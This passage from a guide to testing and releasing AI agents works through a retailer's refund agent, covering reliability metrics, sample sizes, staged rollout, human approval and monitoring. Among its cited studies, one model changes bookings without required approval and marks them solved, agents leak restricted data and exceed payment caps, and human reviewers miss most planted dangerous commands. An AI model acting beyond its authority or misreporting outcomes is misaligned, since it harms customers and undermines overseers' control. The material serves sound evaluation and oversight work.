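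This failure could easily happen at the retailer if it added an agent that offered goodwill credits. Testing each agent separately would show correct refunds and credits within the limit. Only a test in which both agents served the same customer would reveal that the total was too high. Code could grade that test by adding up the payments, as Ma and colleagues did.

Another workplace in the experiment tested whether agents would pass on confidential information. An agent acting for a user asked a specialist agent with wider access for help, and restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the user was allowed to see, but it didn't in any run. All ten models tested failed at least once in both this workplace and the one with the compensation cap. No model was the safest in all five workplaces, so a buyer can't solve the problem just by choosing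 a better model.

### Fixing and retesting

When a test fails, the record of the run should show where the problem began. Ma and colleagues automated diagnosis and repair with an auditor agent that reads this record, a repair agent that changes the workflow, and a reviewer agent that checks the change before a new trial. The auditor had to cite the steps that supported each finding. Of its 81 findings, 80 cited steps that existed in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote a free-form report. A separate check assessed whether the cited steps actually supported the finding.

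The repairs changed the controls around the agents but not the models. In the confidential-information workplace, for example, the repaired system passed the user's permissions along with each request. The original failures occurred only three times in 100 new runs, 20 in each workplace. The researchers ran these retests with a single set of models, so the repairs might work less well with others. New audits of the repaired systems produced 30 further findings outside the original targets.

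Suppose the retailer's agent refunds the wrong blue shirt. The engineers could instruct the agent to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, or they could change the payment tool so that it rejects any request that doesn't identify a single item. The second fix is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. They should rerun all the tests after either fix, because the agent may start asking needless questions about every order.

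They should also keep some tests back from the engineers. Ali and colleagues separate the cases that engineers use to improve the agent from the cases that count towards the decision. Without this separation, the engineers could keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passed every test, and the retailer would learn little about how the agent handles unexpected requests.

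## How many test runs are enough and what result permits release

The retailer has a sandbox, a way to grade the agent's work and some test cases that its engineers have never seen. Before running the tests that count towards release, it has to decide how many runs to make and what result would be good enough. If it waits until afterwards, a team that wants to launch can find an excuse for almost any failure.

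### Why one success rate misleads

Suppose the refund agent handles a certain request correctly in 90% of runs. Over five runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. The chance of five successes is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Researchers call the first measure pass@5 and the second pass^5. Pass@5 suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as a programmer choosing among drafts. Pass^5 is more useful to the retailer because each customer gets only one attempt, and customers with the same problem should get the same answer.

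The share of tasks a model completes every time can be much lower than its success rate on single runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including retail refunds, and ran each model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, succeeded in 57.4% of single runs and completed 17.6% of the tasks on all 20. Requiring success on every run widened the gap between the two models from about nine percentage points to about 30.

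The 47.5% is also far higher than the figure of about 0.03% expected if every task were equally hard, with a 66.5% chance of success on each of 20 runs. Opus 5 must therefore have succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and at others rarely. This lets a deployer identify the difficult requests and send them to a person.

A single test run can also miss a serious fault. In Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a simulated traveller asks to swap a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 hotel booking. Company policy allows this change only with a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs, refunded money and marked the request as solved. A tester who ran the case once would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the fault.

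### How errors add up within a run

If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 80%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), which covers the software that runs agents, explains that steps often don't fail independently because they share inputs. A later check that relies on the same faulty record as an earlier step isn't a separate chance to catch the mistake. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

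An agent that notices a wrong date and looks it up again will do better than 82%, but retries can also get a mistake past a check. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of faulty refunds and the agent may submit each refund up to ten times. If each verdict is independent, a refund that stays faulty will get through about 40% of the time. The retailer should therefore measure complete runs, with the same number of retries as the live agent will have.

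### Measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues group the behaviours they scored into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability of failures, and safety. Safety covers both how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

Their measure of outcome consistency starts with p, the share of runs of one task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by 0.25 puts the variance on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that is high when the runs agree:

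outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if the agent fails all five, because the agent was consistent. The final score is the average across tasks.

Two agents with the same success rate can therefore get very different scores. Suppose both succeed in 60% of runs. One handles the same 60 of 100 requests every time and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in three of every five runs of each request, so it scores 0.04. The retailer would much prefer the consistent agent, since clerks could take over the 40 kinds of request it can't handle.

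An earlier version of the formula overstated the variance, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' results page. That version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored no better than three. The corrected score is still rough with only five runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time in the long run should score 0.64, but its score would average 0.71 over many sets of five runs.

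To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. An agent that reported 90% for every refund and got 90% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but a clerk couldn't use its ratings to decide which refunds to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

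The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how bad the violations are. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and only the worst violation in a run counts. Runs without violations add nothing to the total, so the average harm per run is the share of runs with a violation multiplied by the average severity in those runs:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs)

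Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 runs, with 16 low-severity violations, three medium and one high. The average severity is (16 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 1) / 20, or 0.325. The risk is 0.02 × 0.325, or 0.0065, and the safety score is 0.9935.

An agent with 26 low-severity violations and nothing worse would get the same score. If the one high-severity violation was sending a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer shouldn't treat the two agents as equal. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a small sample with no catastrophe will make the average severity look too low.

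### What 15 models achieved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with further runs to test the effects of faults and rewording.

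Most of the small gain in reliability came on τ-bench, with hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules. Discrimination improved less evenly. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted their failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The retailer shouldn't assume it can catch bad refunds by sending the agent's low-confidence cases to a clerk.

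The slow progress is partly due to how the researchers define reliability. In Princeton's published results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14, presumably because it fails so consistently. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high scores, which leaves less room to improve. The researchers deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, but this means the two scales aren't directly comparable.

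The researchers list other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where they could, they set the models to vary their output as little as possible, which may make the agents look more consistent than in normal use. They did not test deliberate attacks.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study has no results for the later GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, but other tests suggest the problem continued. Radar Digital's *ShellBench*, a news report about a test of 12 models over 53,100 runs, ranks GPT-6 Astra first but says that the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten and that safety failures occurred in 15.7% of attempts.

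Even on easy questions, a single attempt can overstate how consistently a model answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every variant right every time. These figures don't predict how often an agent will fail at work, because the prompts came from questions that at least one model had already failed and the models had no tools.

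Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate tests because current models are far from perfect, and two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Others object that models will become reliable as they become more capable, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent. The evidence on current models is mixed, as newer models break fewer rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

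The retailer can plan its test without settling this argument. A more capable model is more likely to pass, but demonstrating a given failure rate takes the same number of runs.

### How many runs the refund agent needs

Suppose the retailer wants to show that unauthorised refunds occur in fewer than 0.1% of requests. An unauthorised refund is one that its rules forbid the agent to pay, such as a second refund for the same item. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs would be 0.999 to the power of N. The retailer needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

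0.999ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

Here, "with 95% confidence" means that an agent with an error rate at or above the 0.1% limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the limit, known as the rule of three, gives the approximate number of error-free runs needed. If the agent makes mistakes during the test, the retailer needs more runs to support the same claim.

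| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

A few clean test runs don't rule out a high failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises its own rule of giving agents more freedom after ten approvals, calculating that an agent with ten clean runs could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Microsoft later trained the model that had changed hotel bookings without approval, and the model then left the booking alone in all 20 runs. That is a clear improvement on five in 20, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

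Even a true rate of 0.1% may be too high. At 50,000 requests a month, it would mean about 50 unauthorised refunds, worth up to $10,000 at the agent's $200 limit. The chance of at least one unauthorised refund would rise from about 1% after ten requests to nearly 100% after a month.

A strict test will also reject good agents. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, required 100 test runs without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass 37% of the time. The researchers examined four skills that had failed, found abort rates from practically zero to 3–4%, and judged that one of the rejections was probably bad luck.

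The retailer would face the same problem. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure in 4,750 runs would raise its chance of passing to 31%. To give it an 80% chance, the retailer would need about 19,450 runs and would allow up to 12 failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies similar calculations to software that learns by trial and error, also warns that the number of runs grows rapidly as the failure rate approaches the limit.

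### When 3,000 runs are worth much less

The calculation assumes independent runs. Suppose the retailer takes 300 requests and runs each one ten times. If the agent always gives the same result on the same request, 3,000 clean runs provide no more evidence than 300. They would rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 500 unauthorised refunds a month, but not a lower rate.

With real agents, repeated runs of the same request are partly correlated. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs would be worth about 1,070 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.28%. The correlation is hard to estimate when failures are rare, so it is safer to run thousands of different requests once each and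 measure consistency on a separate, smaller set of repeated requests.

The test requests also have to resemble real ones. If 1,000 of the retailer's monthly requests are dishonest and the agent pays 5% of them, those requests alone produce 50 unauthorised refunds a month. A test with only honest customers would not reveal this problem, however many runs it included. The simulated customers in Li and colleagues' test were all cooperative, so its results don't cover this risk either. The retailer should draw its sample from a full year of requests and check that it includes business customers, holiday returns and known fraud in realistic proportions.

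Fraud makes any failure rate less stable. A person who discovers wording that gets an undeserved refund can reuse and share it, so a failure that occurs once in 5,000 test runs could occur hundreds of times in a week. Successful attacks in a test show which weaknesses to fix, but their number doesn't predict how often attackers will exploit those weaknesses.

Help from staff can also distort the result. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that approvals measure how an agent performs under review, while the deployer needs to know how it performs without review. If clerks corrected unclear requests during the trial, the measured success rate would partly reflect their work.

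### Setting the thresholds before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum results before the runs, scoring each measure separately, and making more runs where mistakes are serious. The retailer's thresholds might look like this (all figures are illustrative).

| Measure | Test | Result required for release |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 4,750 different requests, one run each | No more than one |
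| Refunds for the wrong item | The same runs | No more than 10 |
| Repeated success | 200 other requests, five runs each | All five runs correct on at least 190 requests |
| Severe harm: paying someone else's account, revealing another customer's data, or paying over $200 without approval | Every run, including attacks and tool faults | None |

Each threshold should have a reason. Ten wrong-item refunds in 4,750 runs would rule out a rate above about 0.36%, or roughly 180 a month. The retailer had calculated that having clerks approve every refund would pay for itself at about 190 wrong payments a month, if they averaged $200 each. The threshold for repeated success corresponds to about 99% per run if the failures are spread evenly, because 0.99⁵ is 95%.

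Under the last row, one severe failure blocks the release, however good the other results are. If the payment tool stops a forbidden payment, the attempt doesn't block the release, but the retailer should still investigate it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing companies' agents, also holds some rules to a stricter standard than others. It runs each case three to five times and requires every run to succeed on rules about safety, authority and when to decline to act. For ordinary rules, a typical threshold is that 95% of cases succeed on every run. Results are reported for each scenario, so a good result on simple returns can't hide a bad one on damaged goods.

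An agent can meet a 100% pass requirement and still fail in use. If forty safety cases are run five times each and all 200 runs pass, the result rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, even if every run is independent. The veto in the retailer's table has the same weakness, because 4,750 runs without severe harm would still be compatible with about 32 cases a month. A veto can catch a dangerous agent, but passing it doesn't prove that severe harm is rare enough, so those harms also need limits in the payment and email software.

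Fixing the rule in advance also prevents testers from loosening it after a failure. Suppose the retailer plans 3,000 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,750 runs because one failure is acceptable at that size. Either rule alone gives an agent at the 0.1% limit about a 5% chance of passing, but switching between them raises that to about 7.6%. Repeating the whole test raises it further, and an agent at the limit that gets five attempts has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

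If the agent fails, the engineers should find and fix the cause, and the next attempt should use new requests. The retailer should record every attempt, including the failures, and the compliance officer should see the full record before signing. Old failures remain useful as extra tests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds each one permanently to its test collection, so that a later change can't bring back the same fault unnoticed.

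Thresholds for the agent alone don't cover the whole service, because clerks handle the requests it passes on. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for approving company agents that chooses a confidence threshold on one set of cases, then checks it, unchanged, on a separate set. Cases above the threshold go through automatically, and people review the rest. The calculation allows for statistical uncertainty in the agent's success rate but assumes a success rate for the reviewers. The retailer can instead measure its clerks' success rate by giving them some requests with known answers.

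### When the retailer can't afford enough runs

Writing the cases is often the expensive part of a large test. If a clerk needed ten minutes to prepare each of 4,750 requests, the work would take about 790 hours and cost nearly $20,000 at $25 an hour. Using past requests would cost much less. But showing a failure rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing one below 0.001% would take about 300,000.

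Aviation has the same problem. The certification target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Aviation standards therefore also require critical software to behave predictably by design. A deployer can similarly use ordinary code to make an agent's most serious failures impossible.

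*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a cheap model on τ-bench's airline tasks. The model succeeded in 29.6% of single runs but completed only 8.0% of tasks in all five runs. Its rule violations produced no error message, so an operator wouldn't have known when to try again. The researchers added a check in code that blocks a known forbidden action every time. This check can be tested quickly without the model, but it can't stop an action that nobody thought to forbid, so it reduces the need for test runs but doesn't remove it.

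Testing a dangerous outcome in stages can also make a small sample more informative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examined a test in which an AI model had failed all ten attempts at each of four stages of a task. Ten failures at the complete task would have been consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Because the model would have to pass all four stages to succeed, the paper could show a less than 1% chance of even one success in 166 further attempts at the complete task. The weakness of this method is that testers prepared the starting point of each stage, and an agent working alone might reach different ones.

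The retailer could divide fraud into stages in the same way. A false damage claim succeeds only if the agent accepts the photograph, overlooks the customer's history of claims and pays. Testing each stage would show where the protection is weakest. But the retailer shouldn't multiply the failure rates, because a convincing fraudster may be good at getting past all three stages.

Testers can also find more faults on a limited budget by concentrating on risky conditions, which Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. Their examples include planted instructions, corrupted memory and tool faults. A hundred difficult claims will probably reveal more faults than a thousand simple returns. The failure rate in such a test will be higher than in normal use, so the retailer should use the test to find and fix weaknesses and shouldn't report the result as the expected failure rate.

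If the retailer still has too little evidence, it can make a weaker claim and limit what the agent may do. After 300 runs without an unauthorised refund, it could claim a rate below 1%, which allows up to 500 unauthorised refunds a month. At the $200 limit, those could cost $100,000. Cutting the limit to $20 would reduce the maximum to $10,000, the same as for 50 refunds of $200, but many more requests would go to clerks. If the retailer can neither adequately test for a severe harm nor block it in code, a clerk should keep approving the action while the retailer gathers more evidence from real requests.

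## Releasing an agent in stages under human oversight

Even if the refund agent passes every test in a sandbox, real customers will do things the test cases didn't cover. The retailer can limit the damage by giving the agent real work gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend releasing agents in phases, widening their access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and cutting both back after failures.

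### Four stages for the refund agent

The figures in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage | Entry condition | Signal to stop | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the agent works on copies of real requests while clerks settle the originals | It has met the release thresholds in the sandbox, and its credentials can't pay or send anything | An attempt to pay the wrong account or reveal another customer's data | Lead engineer |
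| Internal: the agent serves employees who return their own purchases | It has proposed no more than one unauthorised refund in 4,750 shadow cases | One wrong-account payment or data leak | Head of customer service, if the security team agrees |
| 1% of customers' requests, chosen at random | Staff have rehearsed stopping the agent and have time to check every case | Any severe harm, or two unauthorised refunds in a month | Compliance officer |
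| 10% of requests, then all of them | A month at the previous share without a stop signal | Any severe harm, or ten unauthorised refunds in a month at 10% | Compliance officer, with the board settling disputes |

Any manager on duty can stop the agent at any stage, but only the compliance officer can restart it. A needless stop causes a few hours of queues, which is usually less harmful to the retailer than letting the agent keep paying out money while a manager waits for permission to stop it.

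Hospitals already use shadow stages. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system in Britain's National Health Service that analysed real X-rays without showing clinicians its results. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent trial can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults on incoming cases, but can't directly show whether the system saves staff time or changes their decisions.

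The retailer gets 50,000 requests a month, so it could collect 4,750 shadow cases in three days without risking any money. But a shadow agent can't talk to customers. If it needs to ask which blue shirt a customer meant, it gets no answer, and the trial of that request ends there. Comparing the agent's decisions with the clerks' can also miss errors, because a clerk and the agent may both fail to spot the same false claim.

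Employees can answer the agent's questions and are likely to report faults. They also know the returns policy and could lose their jobs for cheating, so this stage is better at finding broken connections between systems than at finding fraud.

### GovTech's coding assistants

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech), which builds digital services for the government, released coding assistants in phases. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks. In October 2025 it gave its own employees Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that could act as agents, and added Claude Code in April 2026. It started with its own staff because it could train a small group of developers in one organisation more easily than the whole government.

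In the first phase, developers could use the assistants only on systems that had lower levels of data access and were not critical infrastructure. GovTech also barred connections to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools and data. This kept each assistant within the developer's own environment. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and tried out a way to reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox, then attacked these safeguards to test them.

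The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case study in May 2026. GovTech planned to include developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors. Its own developers would get MCP connections first, starting with the design tool Figma, and others would follow depending on demand and risk.

Most of the published lessons are about inconvenience. GovTech fixed some network settings and replaced the complicated local set-up that its MCP scheme had required. It also found that constant requests for approval were a burden, so it let developers choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without asking. These changes matter for safety too, because people tend to work around controls that slow them down.

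The case study doesn't report how many incidents occurred or any result that GovTech had to reach before starting the second phase. It is a good example of limiting exposure by user, tool and system, but it doesn't show that the first phase would have revealed a serious fault. Some of the early caution seems to have become permanent, since GovTech's *Building better, faster* says that engineers' access to tools such as Claude Code depends on their role and the sensitivity of the code.

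### Why a quiet first month says little

At 1% of traffic, the refund agent would handle 500 requests a month. If it makes an unauthorised refund on 0.1% of requests, the chance of a month without any is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. At 10% of traffic it would handle 5,000 requests, and the chance falls to 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%.

| True rate of unauthorised refunds | Expected number a month at full traffic | Chance of none in 500 requests | Chance of none in 5,000 requests |
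|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 22% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

At 1% of traffic, the agent would handle about 500 requests in its first month. Even if it issued unauthorised refunds at three times the 0.1% limit, it would have more than a one-in-five chance of issuing none that month. By the rule of three, 500 clean requests rule out only rates above about 0.6%, and a 0.6% rate would mean 300 unauthorised refunds a month at full traffic. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 3,000 clean requests, which would take six months to collect at 1% of traffic but only 18 days at 10%.

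The stop signals have the same limitation. If the true rate were 0.3%, the agent would have only a 44% chance of making at least two unauthorised refunds in a month at 1% of traffic, but about a 93% chance of making at least ten at 10% of traffic. The 1% stage is useful for finding frequent faults and practising the response to them, but the retailer shouldn't treat it as evidence about rare ones.

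These calculations also assume that staff notice every violation. Violations are harder to notice in live use because nobody has written down the correct results beforehand, as clerks did for the sandbox, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund won't complain. If staff check only 500 of the 5,000 requests, the chance of finding no violation at a true rate of 0.1% goes back up to 61%.

Fraud may increase as the agent takes on more work. When the retailer assigns 1% of requests to the agent at random, a fraudster reaches it about once in a hundred attempts and can't easily practise on it. At full traffic, every attempt reaches the agent, so the retailer can't infer from a clean record at 1% how the agent will cope with fraudsters who have learnt its weaknesses.

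### How well people catch an agent's errors

The retailer plans to have clerks approve refusals and refunds above $200, which protects customers and the company only if the clerks notice when the agent is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, can keep them from noticing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A clerk would make the first kind of error by approving a $350 refund although the photograph shows no damage, and the second by not checking a customer's claim history because the agent didn't mention it.

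Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI advice but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the results show how people respond to apparent AI advice, not how a real product performs.

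Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of human approval for agents' actions. Partway through sessions in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make this check the default in place of individual approvals.

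The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than a company's own staff. They blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both methods would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, although the study gives little reason to expect a tired reviewer to catch much.

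People can miss an agent's errors even when they try to check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code which passed the visible checks. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust their approval.

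Seeing an obvious failure made the participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If clerks behave similarly, an alarming incident won't keep them alert for long.

Better screens may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, on how to present an agent's steps for review. The final design helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.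 The retailer's clerks should therefore check the order and the photograph, and treat the agent's account of its reasoning as secondary.

None of these experiments involved refunds. A clerk may judge a photograph of a broken lamp better than a programmer judges an unfamiliar command, so the retailer needs to measure how many mistakes its own clerks catch. Still, the results weaken the case for having clerks approve every small refund. Doing so would break even at about 940 wrong refunds a month if clerks caught every mistake, but at about 2,340, or 5% of the total, if they caught 40%.

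### The load on the approvers

At full traffic, about 5,000 requests a month would need a clerk's approval. The earlier plan allowed two minutes for each, but opening the photograph and the customer's history could easily take three, for a total of 250 hours a month, the working time of about one and a half people. At three minutes each, a clerk would reach the fiftieth approval after two and a half hours, and testers in Anthropic's study who had seen that many requests caught very little.

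Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills overseers need. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their knowledge of the work. The retailer could have clerks handle approvals for no more than two hours at a time and settle requests themselves for the rest of the day.

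The choice of agent also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 50,000 requests a month, that difference would mean 4,800 more reviews, or 240 more hours of work.

People look for ways to avoid reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make the command's effect clear. According to IMDA, the Chinese technology company Tencent addresses the second problem in its coding agent by adding a plain-language explanation of complex commands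 and their side effects.

A good approval request for a refund would show the item's price, the photograph and the customer's recent claims on one screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action is reversible. For refunds above $500, the retailer could hide the agent's recommendation until the clerk has decided, since Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it first. This would take longer, so it makes sense only for the most expensive cases.

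The agent should have no part in deciding which cases go to a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators to decide that, and the retailer's payment system already holds every refund above $200. A held refund waits if no clerk is available, which follows IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when the approval process fails.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long each review takes. A low override rate may mean that clerks approve everything or that the agent is usually right. If clerks reject 2% of proposals, the retailer can't tell from that rate whether they caught all the errors or half of them.

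Response times can reveal the most careless reviews. A clerk who usually approves refunds in ten seconds probably isn't opening the photographs. Longer reviews are harder to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code. A minimum review time could backfire, because a clerk can wait three minutes without reading anything.

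Organisations can measure detection more directly by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch. Airports use the same idea when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners in practice and gives them feedback. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring review at AI companies by the share of planted flaws that nobody catches. They estimate that staff at these companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do, so a missed flaw is unlikely to be reviewed again.

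The retailer could plant 50 faulty proposals among the 5,000 each month. Suppose clerks catch 35 of them, or 70%, and also find 70 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 100 errors and the clerks missed about 30. With only 50 planted cases, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to 81%, so the retailer should combine several months of results before judging the process and many more before judging any one clerk.

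Planted errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as refunding the wrong shirt, or the detection rate won't show how well clerks catch those mistakes. The payment system must block planted errors so that no money goes out if a clerk approves one. The retailer should tell clerks that it plants errors and show them any they miss by the end of the day. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, clerks may start rejecting legitimate refunds to be safe, so the retailer should also watch for a rise in wrongful rejections.

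### Monitoring, stopping and reversing

Since people can't read every trajectory at full traffic, software has to pick out the ones that need attention. IMDA advises giving priority to high-risk actions and deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. The following is an example set of alerts for the refund agent, which the retailer could build or buy.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
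|---|---|---|
| Attempt to open another customer's order | One attempt | Software ends the run and alerts the security team |
| Total refunds | Twice the normal sum for that hour | The payment system holds new refunds until a manager investigates |
| Repeated tool calls | The same call five times in one run | The run ends and a clerk takes the request |
| Email and payment record disagree | One customer told of a refund that doesn't exist | A clerk contacts the customer that day |
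| Refusals that clerks overturn | More than 10% in a week | The head of customer service reviews a sample |

The fourth signal is based on the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to compare agents' reports with system logs. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, because a faulty or compromised agent could otherwise alter the records needed to investigate it.

To stop the agent, the security team should revoke its payment credential, because that works whatever the model does. The payment tool must then finish or cancel any refund in progress, so that an order doesn't show a refund that the customer never received. Staff should rehearse this before the agent serves its first real customer and again each time its share of traffic increases.

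The agent gets harder to switch off as it succeeds and takes on more requests. At 1% of traffic, clerks can easily take back 500 requests. At full traffic, they would have to take back 45,000 small refunds a month, and the retailer may no longer employ the nine or so people needed. IMDA also warns that staff can forget how to do a process manually. The retailer could keep a simple returns form ready, which would settle many ordinary requests while the agent is off.

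Reversing an action takes preparation too. Once money reaches a customer's account, the retailer may not get it back. If the payment system holds each refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel a bad batch before the money is sent, though every customer then waits an extra day. Refunds total about $60,000 on a normal day, so the hold could prevent a large loss if the alert comes in time. The retailer should also keep the last version of the agent that worked well, including its instructions and settings. It can restore that version only if the supplier still offers the same model, which is one reason to have the contract guarantee continued access to it.

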